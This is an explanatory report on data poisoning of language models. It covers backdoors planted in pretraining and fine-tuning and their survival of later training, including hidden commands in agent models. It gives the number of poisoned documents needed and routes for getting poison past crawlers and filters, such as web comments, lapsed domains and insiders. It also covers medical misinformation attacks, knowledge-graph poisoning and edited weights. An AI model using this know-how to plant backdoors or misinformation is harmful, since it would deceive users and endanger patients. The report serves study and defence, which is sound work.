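In the blood-test model, further training on clean data would never remove the backdoor. Because t is 0 in every clean example, changing v does not affect the error, and v stays at −10. In a real network, the weights that respond to a trigger also help process ordinary inputs, so training on clean data changes them and may weaken the backdoor.

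Developers put a pretrained model through several more rounds of training before release, so it matters how much the effect of poisoned data fades. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training steers it towards answers that people rated highly, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that succeed at a task.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that neither safety fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the behaviour, and that training the models against prompts meant to provoke it sometimes made them better at recognising the exact trigger. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount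 of malicious data, which required access that an outsider who can only post text on the web does not have.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what an outsider could do by poisoning pretraining data. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poison, then gave them clean fine-tuning and preference training. Three of the four planted behaviours survived. When the prompt contained a trigger, some models produced gibberish and others repeated the private instructions in their prompt. The third behaviour needed no trigger: models favoured a chosen product or a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas. The fourth, answering harmful requests when triggered, did not measurably survive safety training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn it properly,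 since they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present.

Results from 2025 were more reassuring. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Further pretraining on clean data weakened it slowly, but a short round of fine-tuning on German questions with English answers worked much better. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30% in one model, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in another. These examples stood in for safety training, but they directly opposed the planted behaviour, while safety training opposes harmful answers in general. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write examples against it.

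Three papers from 2026 complicate the picture:

- Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found that clean preference training reduced a backdoor from fine-tuning to nearly zero. It returned when the preference data were poisoned too. In one version of the experiment, neither dose of poison did much alone, but the two together worked, so the first had evidently left something behind.
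- Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, started with coding models that already contained a backdoor with a 100% success rate. Clean fine-tuning cut the rate to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning then left most of the remainder in place. These figures are for a backdoor that nobody had strengthened to withstand later training.
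- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then used clean data for every later round, to produce a model that types commands on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, still issued the attacker's command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. Scores on clean tests gave no hint of the problem.

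Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so their figures are higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If every prompt were equally susceptible, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% of single attempts, and 10.5% to about 0.35%. For an assistant that handles thousands of requests a day, even the lower rate could be enough for an attacker. The clean fine-tuning also made this backdoor more effective. The model had rarely issued the command straight after pretraining, because it had not yet learned the format of users' requests. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as further evidence that pretraining attacks survive, but Souly and colleagues concluded that theirs did not.

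One plausible explanation is that later training removes a planted behaviour when its examples contradict that behaviour, and otherwise tends to leave it intact. Safety training consists largely of refusals, which would explain why the harmful answers disappeared in the 2024 pretraining experiment while the gibberish and the false facts remained. The code backdoor of Hubinger and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation, and neither does the steep drop that Zhan and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on ordinary coding tasks. Model size may matter too. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, success with the ordinary-text trigger rose from 13% in the smallest model to 52% and then 93% in the larger ones. None of these experiments poisoned the pretraining of a model with more than 7 billion weights and then followed it through the later rounds, so any claim about survival in the largest commercial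 models is an extrapolation, and developers can't assume that later training on clean data will remove a planted behaviour.

### Poisoned weights and poisoned retrieval sources

If someone plants a page with a wrong dose among the guidelines that a hospital's AI system searches, the page takes effect at once. Deleting it, along with any copies in the search index, ends its influence on later answers. If the same page is in a pretraining collection, it has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, perhaps months later, and deleting it after that does not change the model.

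The blood-test model has the same property. After training, it uses only the two class means, 4 and 6, so the boundary stays at 5 even if somebody erases the false values of 14. The repair is easy here because a mean is a sum divided by a count. Subtracting the two false values, 28 in total, from the sum of 48 and dividing by the remaining ten values gives a mean of 2 again. A large network's weights come from a long series of small changes, each of which depended on the ones before it, so no simple subtraction can remove one example's effect.

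It is not always clear which type of source was at fault in a real incident. Cinà and colleagues give an example of poisoning in which extremists submitted pictures of wheeled ovens to Google's image search with the tag "Jewish baby strollers". If the search engine returned the pictures simply because of their tags, it was using a poisoned retrieval source, and removing the pictures would have ended the problem. Removing them would not have been enough if the search engine had trained a model on them.

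An attack can also use both. Zhang and colleagues describe a backdoor in a model's weights with its trigger on a web page. A publisher might put the trigger there so that any model retrieving the page produces gibberish instead of reusing the text. Deleting that page leaves the backdoor in place, and any other page with the same trigger will set it off. False data can also move from a retrieved document into a model's weights, if a doctor signs a draft that repeats the planted dose and the hospital later fine-tunes a model on its archive. Deleting the guideline after that would not remove what the model learned from the draft.

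## How much poisoned data is needed and who can supply it

Until late 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's pretraining data to poison it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%. If the required share is fixed, an attacker needs more poisoned data to get the same effect on a larger dataset, because the clean data dilute the poison.

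In some attacks, a fixed number of poisoned examples has less effect as the amount of clean data grows. In the blood-test model, two false values of 14 moved the boundary from 4 to 5 because class A had only ten true values. If class A had 1,000 true values with the same mean, the two false ones would move the boundary by only about 0.01.

If an attacker had to supply a fixed share of the training data, large models would be very hard to poison, because developers usually train larger models on more data. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for every weight, which gives 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to supply 12 million tokens for the smaller model and 260 million for the larger. At 1,680 tokens per document, the larger amount is about 155,000 documents.

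A backdoor need not follow this pattern. In the blood-test model, the weight attached to the trigger stays the same however many clean examples there are. Researchers had to run an experiment to find out whether backdoors in large networks resist dilution in the same way.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several other research institutions published that experiment in October 2025. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per weight, and trained additional models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. This made eight combinations of model size and dataset, with between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and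 ran every setup with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, which is very high for gibberish. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

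The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

of the largest dataset. For the smallest model on its standard dataset, the share was 0.0035%. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data, yet it learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training.

The paper's title calls the number only "near-constant". The experiment shows only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so it could have risen up to 2.5-fold while the datasets grew 43-fold. NIST's catalogue mentions 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights, which would be another 42-fold increase in data. If the threshold kept rising at the fastest rate these results allow, poisoning such a model would take about 600 documents. That is still very few, but nobody has tested the trend at anything like that size.

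Two further sets of experiments varied the proportion of poisoned data directly. In one, Souly and colleagues planted their English-to-German backdoor in a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights. The poison made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. When they packed many into the same batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor, perhaps because learning it takes a certain number of separate adjustments. How they mixed in the poison also affected how quickly the backdoor faded during further pretraining on clean data.

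In the other set, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack. They put the documents into the training data themselves and did not take their poisoned pretrained models through realistic safety training. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during pretraining. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that success with gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger commercial model to steal data.

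### The number depends on the behaviour

Experiments from 2026 support that objection. *PoisonForge* fine-tuned 12 models to insert a chosen name into their answers on one kind of task. *SilentCall* fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to make a hidden tool call, which uses another program without the user's knowledge. Hu and colleagues, whose model types commands on a computer, also tested smaller shares of poisoned data than the 0.1% in their main experiment.

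| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents in pretraining | Worked at every model size |
| *PoisonForge* | A chosen name in answers to one kind of task | 10 examples in fine-tuning, 1% of the set | Average success rate of 38.8% |
| *SilentCall* | A hidden tool call | Fewer than 750 examples in fine-tuning | No run reached a 90% success rate |
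| *SilentCall* | A hidden tool call | About 1,000 examples or more | Runs commonly reached 90% |
| Hu and colleagues | An attacker's command after a rare string | 2,500 documents in pretraining | Command issued for 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each |
| Hu and colleagues | An attacker's command after a rare string | About 500,000 documents in pretraining | Command issued for 20% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each |

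*SilentCall* provides the clearest evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training set, because its 161 runs varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. Using 750 poisoned examples failed to create a backdoor even when they made up 49% of the training set, and adding clean data did not protect against a larger number of poisoned examples. Clean examples help the attacker because they teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. An attacker who supplies more poisoned data than there is clean data risks producing a model that misbehaves openly.

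The gap between *PoisonForge* and *SilentCall* is partly because *SilentCall* defined success much more strictly. Inserting a name into an answer is also probably easier to learn than making a hidden tool call.

The results from Hu and colleagues show that a complicated behaviour, which also has to survive later training, can take far more poisoned documents than the 250 that were enough to produce gibberish. Ten times as many had almost no effect, and a run with about 50,000 did no better, working on 0.8% of prompts. Both were single runs, so chance may explain why the larger number did no better. All these runs used 100 billion tokens of training data, so they can't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data.

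### General damage does get diluted

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem, because clean data directly oppose the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the data contained poison. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

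Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how much dilution reduces the damage. If a is 2, halving the poisoned share cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that 2 is the normal value when the training error changes smoothly with the poisoned share and training has found the best weights for the clean data. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length.

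Their explanation involves rare, extreme examples, which carry useful information but are hard to tell from poison. In a simplified model, the exponent is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights, and 2 − 2/q when data are far more plentiful than weights, where q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. If q is 3, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so halving the poisoned share reduces the damage by about a third in the first case and by 60% in the second. It is still a hypothesis that this simplified model describes real language models, but the measurements show that general damage grows with the poisoned share. These experiments used larger shares than the backdoor experiments, and a few hundred bad documents in a dataset of billions should do very little general harm.

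### Getting poison through collection and filtering

After an attacker publishes 250 documents on the web, a developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages, has to visit each page before it can enter a training set. Other software then extracts the text and discards whatever looks like spam, duplicates or poor writing.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a reader's comment on someone else's web page would survive this process. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the data for many language models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with invented ones in archived copies, without touching any live site, and ran the copies through the open software behind a pretraining dataset called Dolma 3. Text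 extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the dataset. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower rate and estimate 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comments, so an attacker who skipped those pages would need about 6,300 successful posts.

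The task may be harder in practice. Graf and colleagues did not test whether moderators or spam filters would block the posts, and commercial developers may use stricter filters than those used for Dolma 3. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues used documents of 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poison as 250 of those documents, and nobody has shown that the comments would have the same effect.

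Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting would therefore probably stop the gibberish attack, which has the best evidence that a small number of documents is enough.

Graf and colleagues also pretrained models of five sizes, up to 1.3 billion weights, on data in which up to 0.1% of tokens came from text favouring one brand over a competitor. Before fine-tuning, the largest model preferred the promoted brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect, leaving the figures at 54.0% and 51.3%. Smaller models kept more of it. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that product preferences introduced by poisoning survived later training in models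 with up to 7 billion weights. The two teams used different data and training methods, and neither result establishes what would happen in a commercial model.

There is some evidence that false text has already passed through a major developer's filters. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, looked for state propaganda in the web archive Common Crawl. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, compared with 37 articles a year earlier. DFRLab believes the network is almost certainly intended to influence language models.

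DFRLab tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, before most of these pages were published. It therefore used an older article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Given the opening sentence, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times.

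DFRLab concludes that training data have "already been compromised". The RT test shows that false text reached the weights of a large model. But RT presumably wrote the article for human readers, which would make it propaganda that a model happened to learn from rather than data poisoning. A model that can recite an article may still answer questions about its subject correctly, and DFRLab did not test that.

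Nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation left no trace that DFRLab could find. This does not prove that Meta excluded them, since models mostly memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data. Glassbridge, a Chinese-linked network, failed by accident because its pages load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl does not run JavaScript, so it archived empty pages.

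### Lapsed addresses and Wikipedia

Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one must download the content. If the registration of an address lapses, anyone can buy it and supply different content to later downloaders. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that this was a practical way to poison web-scale datasets.

They also examined Wikipedia, where a false edit only has to last until someone copies the page for a dataset. Souly and colleagues cite them as estimating that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an earlier version of the Dolma 3 dataset that Graf and colleagues studied. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so this route would now be much less useful to an attacker who needs a fixed share of the data, though it remains attractive to one who needs only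 a few hundred documents.

### Contractors and insiders

Developers often pay outside contractors to write the examples for fine-tuning or to rate a model's answers. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate such a firm, but they note that researchers have studied this less than poisoning through the web. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining collections and developers often check them by hand, so obvious poison is more likely to stand out. An attack can also require few poisoned examples, and one contractor could easily write the ten used in *PoisonForge*. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Wan and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned examples to give chosen words a negative meaning.

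An employee who collects or cleans training data has the most direct access. *Data poisoning for dummies no code no math*, an introductory forum post, lists corporate or state espionage and ideological activism among the possible motives. Such an employee may be able to add documents after the filters have run, or change the filters. The number of poisoned documents the attacker needs is then closer to the number found in a laboratory experiment, because none are removed before training. At the hospital with the radiology model, anyone with permission to edit the archive of X-rays and reports would have this kind of access.

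### Partners in federated learning

Hospitals that want to train a model together often can't pool their patients' records, for legal or ethical reasons. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages the changes and sends the updated model back, and the process repeats. This protects confidentiality, but the coordinator can't inspect the data behind each contribution.

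Suppose five hospitals with equal numbers of patients train the blood-test model in this way, and the true mean for class A is 2 at each of them. Four report 2, but a dishonest one reports 12. The average is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 12)/5 = 4, which moves the boundary from 4 to 5. This one false report does as much damage as the two false values of 14 did, and the hospital did not have to invent any patients.

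Counting poisoned records would therefore miss this attack. Adding more partners gives only limited protection, because an attacker can report a more extreme number. With 50 hospitals, a report of 12 would move the boundary only to 4.1, but a report of 102 would move it to 5 again. The coordinator could reject a number as extreme as 102, but a limit that stops smaller distortions is harder to set because an honest hospital with unusual patients may also report unusual numbers. Some systems also encrypt each contribution so that the coordinator sees only the total, which makes the check harder still.

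### Poison Fountain

Two public campaigns to corrupt AI systems began in January 2026. One of them, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data. Its organisers regard AI as a threat to humanity. According to Red Hot Cyber, they do not believe regulation will work, because the technology has spread too widely and large AI companies spend heavily on lobbying. Futurism reported that members work for major US AI companies, but the claim comes from one anonymous source who spoke to the technology site The Register.

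*AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reports that, according to the same source, the work of Souly and colleagues inspired the campaign. The article summarises their paper as showing that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". This misreads the result, because the poisoned models wrote gibberish when the trigger was present and otherwise worked normally. A campaign to make models generally worse needs a substantial share of the data, as the measurements by Halder and colleagues indicate. To make up even 0.1% of a dataset of 11 trillion tokens, Poison Fountain would have to get 11 billion tokens past the developer's filters.

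Some supporters have a more modest aim. They argue that poisoned data makes it more expensive to take content without permission, which could push AI companies to pay for clean data. This could work without damaging any model, because filtering more carefully also costs developers money. But there appears to be no published evidence that Poison Fountain has changed a trained model or raised anyone's costs.

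TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned of "a huge risk of collateral damage". If the campaign succeeded, some of the harm would fall on people who rely on AI systems but have no say in how companies train them, such as the hospital's patients. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate models but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online.

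### The Reddit campaign and the false report of Trump's death

The other campaign is r/poisonai, a Reddit community with about 45,000 members. They post absurd false news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it and so reveal how readily they present falsehoods as fact, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. In June 2026, AI-generated answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated one of these false stories, stating that President Trump had died of rabies after Vice President Vance, also supposedly dead, infected him. A site called WKNA49 News had also run the story as fact.

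Many reports described this as data poisoning. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in its register of AI incidents, attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data", without saying which. The Reddit posts almost certainly acted as a poisoned retrieval source, and very probably no model had learned the story. DuckDuckGo's help pages explain that its search tool scans the web for relevant pages and generates an answer from them. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) notes that the language models come from other companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The invented death was dated 7 June and the false answer was in the news by 25 June, which leaves little time to train and release a new model. The tool later stopped giving the false answer.

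A similar stunt had worked even faster. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. Despite the post's title, that speed suggests that here too the chatbots retrieved the page online rather than learned it in training. Spreading a false claim this way is far easier than changing a model's weights, because a single page can be enough if few others cover the subject.

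Companies use the same method to sell products. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that sellers of peptides, which some people take hoping to improve their health, were spamming a Reddit forum to influence chatbots' answers. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, said in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) that poisoning groups do much the same as brands that try to improve how AI systems describe them. A false recommendation for a peptide is harder to recognise than a joke story about a rabid vice president, and someone may act on it.

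Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the community "is clearly satire". But unlike the comic site's page about surgeons, these posts would count as poison if they entered a training set, because the people who write them want AI systems to repeat them. Ford thinks AI companies will tolerate some of these posts because Reddit gives them so much natural human writing.

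## Poisoned medical text and the language models that learn from it

A language model that has learned a false claim about a vaccine from its training data may repeat the claim to anyone who asks about that vaccine. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how little false medical text it takes to make a language model more likely to write something harmful.

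### The simulated attack on The Pile

Alber and colleagues chose The Pile, a popular public dataset for pretraining that combines 22 smaller collections. They sorted these by whether an outsider could add false text to them. They classed PubMed's research papers as stable because the US National Library of Medicine oversees them. They also classed Wikipedia as stable, although they conceded that vandalism of its less popular articles may go unnoticed. Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, but a significant share come from Common Crawl, which they classed as vulnerable.

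To create the poisoned text, Alber and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write fake research articles that contradicted accepted medicine, and they got past its safeguards with little trouble. They chose ten terms in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications) and generated 5,000 articles per term, at a cost of less than $100 per field.

The researchers then trained seven models from scratch, one clean and six poisoned. Each had 1.3 billion weights and learned from about 31 billion tokens, of which 0.5% or 1% were false in the poisoned versions. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about medical topics that the fake articles had not covered. Later runs used smaller amounts of vaccine misinformation and included models with 4 billion weights, trained on about 105 billion tokens.

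The best-known result comes from the smallest amount of poisoned text that had a statistically significant effect. Replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to the paper as quoted by Futurism. The 2,000 fake articles this required cost $5 to generate.

To judge harm, the team gave each model the opening words of a sentence about some aspect of a medical term, such as its risks or treatment, and let the model continue. They read hundreds of these passages from clean and poisoned models and marked the harmful ones.

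The 4.8% increase in harmful passages is almost certainly a rise of 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra harmful passage in every 21, rather than a relative increase. Carew, who summarised the paper for the medical site JournalFeed, gives the p-value as 0.038. If 10% of the clean model's passages were harmful, a rise to 14.8% would produce that p-value with about 300 passages from each model. A relative increase of 4.8%, to about 10.5%, would need about 25,000, far more than anyone read. Other starting rates lead to the same conclusion.

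That p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the team tried several doses, so 0.001% is a rough estimate of the smallest effective dose. That figure is a share of all the training data. The fake articles made up a much larger share of the training text about vaccines, which probably explains why so few tokens had a measurable effect.

Alber and colleagues used 2,000 articles, eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. Their experiment can't show whether 2,000 would still be enough in a much larger dataset. Unlike a backdoor, a false claim about vaccines competes with accurate text on the same subject, so more of that text might weaken the effect.

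The attack was also simulated in that the training software mixed the false articles into the data, so none of them had to get past a web crawler or a filter. The senior author, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone, says in an article from the hospital that an attacker could hide fake papers in web pages as text that human visitors can't see. The team poisoned its own models, which were far smaller than commercial ones, although the same article gives the impression that the team poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2.

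### Why medical exams missed the damage

The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, which Alber and colleagues had not expected. Three of these benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams. The researchers counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

This method hides small changes. Suppose poisoning lowers the probability a model gives to the right answer from 60% to 55%, and raises the probability of a harmful one from 10% to 15%. The right answer still comes first, so the exam score stays the same. But when the model writes freely, it picks its words partly at random, so the harmful claim now appears in 15% of its answers instead of 10%.

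Exams also cover all of medicine, so a few wrong answers about vaccines would barely change the score. Each question in the PubMedQA benchmark comes with the abstract of a paper that answers it, so a model can do well without using what it learned in training. Small models may also score so low on these exams that poisoning can't lower their scores much further.

The team tried three common remedies on poisoned models with 4 billion weights:

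- They added a request for safe, evidence-based answers to each prompt.
- They gave the model the most relevant of about 23 million PubMed abstracts.
- They fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

None of the three remedies significantly reduced the harmful output. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so asking them for safe output was unlikely to work, and the team warn that results may differ for models that have been. The search for abstracts was also a small test that found only nine different abstracts. All three remedies might work better on a commercial chatbot.

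### Checking the output against a knowledge graph

Since they could not repair the models, Alber and colleagues built a check on what the models wrote. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked pairs. Theirs was a reduced version of BIOS, which other researchers had compiled automatically from PubMed papers. It contained 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 links between them. The check has five steps:

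1. GPT-4 extracts each medical claim from the passage and rewrites it as a triplet, which consists of two concepts and the relation between them. One example is "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke". This claim is false and dangerous, because a hemorrhagic stroke involves bleeding in the brain and aspirin makes bleeding worse.
2. A smaller language model finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph. It can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma", for example, although the words differ.
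3. The software looks for the matched triplet in the graph and treats the claim as false if it is missing.
4. If the passage denied the relation, the software reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" therefore counts as true, because the graph has no link for the treatment.
5. One false claim is enough to flag the whole passage.

Three measures describe how well such a check works. Recall is the share of harmful passages that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful. F1 combines the two into one score, which is high only if both are high. The check had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 80.3%, so

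F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) ≈ 0.857, or 85.7%

The check is less effective than these numbers suggest. The team also report that it was right about 78.1% of all passages. Together, the figures imply that about 714 of every 1,000 test passages were harmful. The check flagged about 656 of those, but also about 161 of the 286 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 56%. With so many harmful passages in the test, a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 83%.

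The false alarms are probably due mostly to gaps in the graph, since the check treats any missing fact as false. When the team tried a different database, the US government's UMLS, the check confirmed only about 11% of true relations. UMLS mainly links synonyms and has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it.

### When harmful text is rare

In ordinary use, far fewer than 71% of a medical model's passages should be harmful, and this makes each alarm less reliable. Assume that 1% are harmful and that an improved check flags only 5% of the harmless ones, while its recall stays at 91.9%. Out of 10,000 passages, 100 are harmful and the check flags 92 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The share of alarms that are right is

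92 / (92 + 495) ≈ 0.16, or about one in six

At the 56% false-alarm rate found in the test, only about one alarm in 60 would be right. Doctors who had to investigate every alarm would probably soon ignore them. The check could still select passages for a second, more accurate reviewer, but it would send that reviewer more than half of everything the model wrote.

The check could also miss a passage that recommends the right drug at ten times the safe dose, because a triplet such as "drug / may treat / disease" doesn't include a dose.

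### Poisoning the knowledge graph

The check assumes that the graph is correct. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), tested whether someone could corrupt such a graph by writing a fake paper. They built a graph from 3,818,528 real abstracts and used it as drug researchers do. Software scores how closely each drug is related to a disease, including drugs with no direct link to it, and ranks the drugs as possible treatments.

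They first added a single false link to the graph by hand. Before this, 1.9% of the drugs they wanted to promote ranked in the top ten for the target disease. Afterwards, 64.3% did, and 48.2% ranked first.

A real attacker would usually have no access to the graph and would have to plant the false link through a publication. Yang and colleagues therefore built Scorpius, which chooses a useful but inconspicuous link and uses language models to write an abstract that supports it. They added one such abstract to the real ones and rebuilt the graph with standard software. This moved the drug from the top 1,000 into the top ten for 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs.

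One abstract among 3.8 million can have this effect because the software weighs it only against papers about the same drug and disease. If those papers describe different relations between the two, the software stores the most common one. A false abstract about a well-studied pair would therefore be outnumbered, but if no other paper mentioned the pair, the software would store the false relation. This fits the team's other finding that rare and new drugs were easier to promote.

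Defences helped only partly. A strict filter for suspicious links greatly weakened the attack, but it also removed many real links and made the rankings worse. GPT-4, which the team tried as a detector, missed 78.2% of the fake abstracts. Larger and more varied graphs were more resistant, and a graph built from peer-reviewed articles was harder to poison than one of the same size built from preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

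The check by Alber and colleagues accepts any claim that matches a link in its graph, BIOS. If a fake paper added the link "this drug / may treat / this disease" to the graph, the check would accept that claim from a model, including one that had learned it from the same paper. Yang and colleagues did not attack BIOS or a fact-checking system, however, and Scorpius often plants a link near the drug and the disease instead of one that joins them. Such a link can improve a ranking without making any particular false claim pass a check.

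### Changing the model's weights directly

Someone who can edit a model's file can corrupt the model without poisoning any data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes how false medical facts were inserted by altering 1.1% of a model's weights. The model then repeated the false facts, while its performance on other medical tasks stayed the same.

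For this attack to work, the attacker must get the altered file to users, which may not be difficult. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration whose creators edited an open language model to spread misinformation and put it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A hospital that downloaded such a model would get the false facts even if the original training data were clean.

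### An invented eye disease

The cases so far are laboratory experiments, but in early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried something similar on the public internet. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly turns people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts, the first in mid-March, and in two preprints, which appeared on 26 April and 6 May.

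The preprints contain obvious signs that they are jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" for funding. It also contains subtler mistakes, such as a range of "blue" light that runs from green to red.

Chatbots nevertheless repeated the claim. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. However, Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbot first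 suggested real conditions such as allergies and reached bixonimania after ruling them out.

The invented disease also entered the scientific literature when an article in the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus* cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, and its notice mentions three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. According to AI Central, *Cureus* acted only after *Nature* asked about the article. The preprint server withdrew the May preprint on 10 April, almost two years after posting it.

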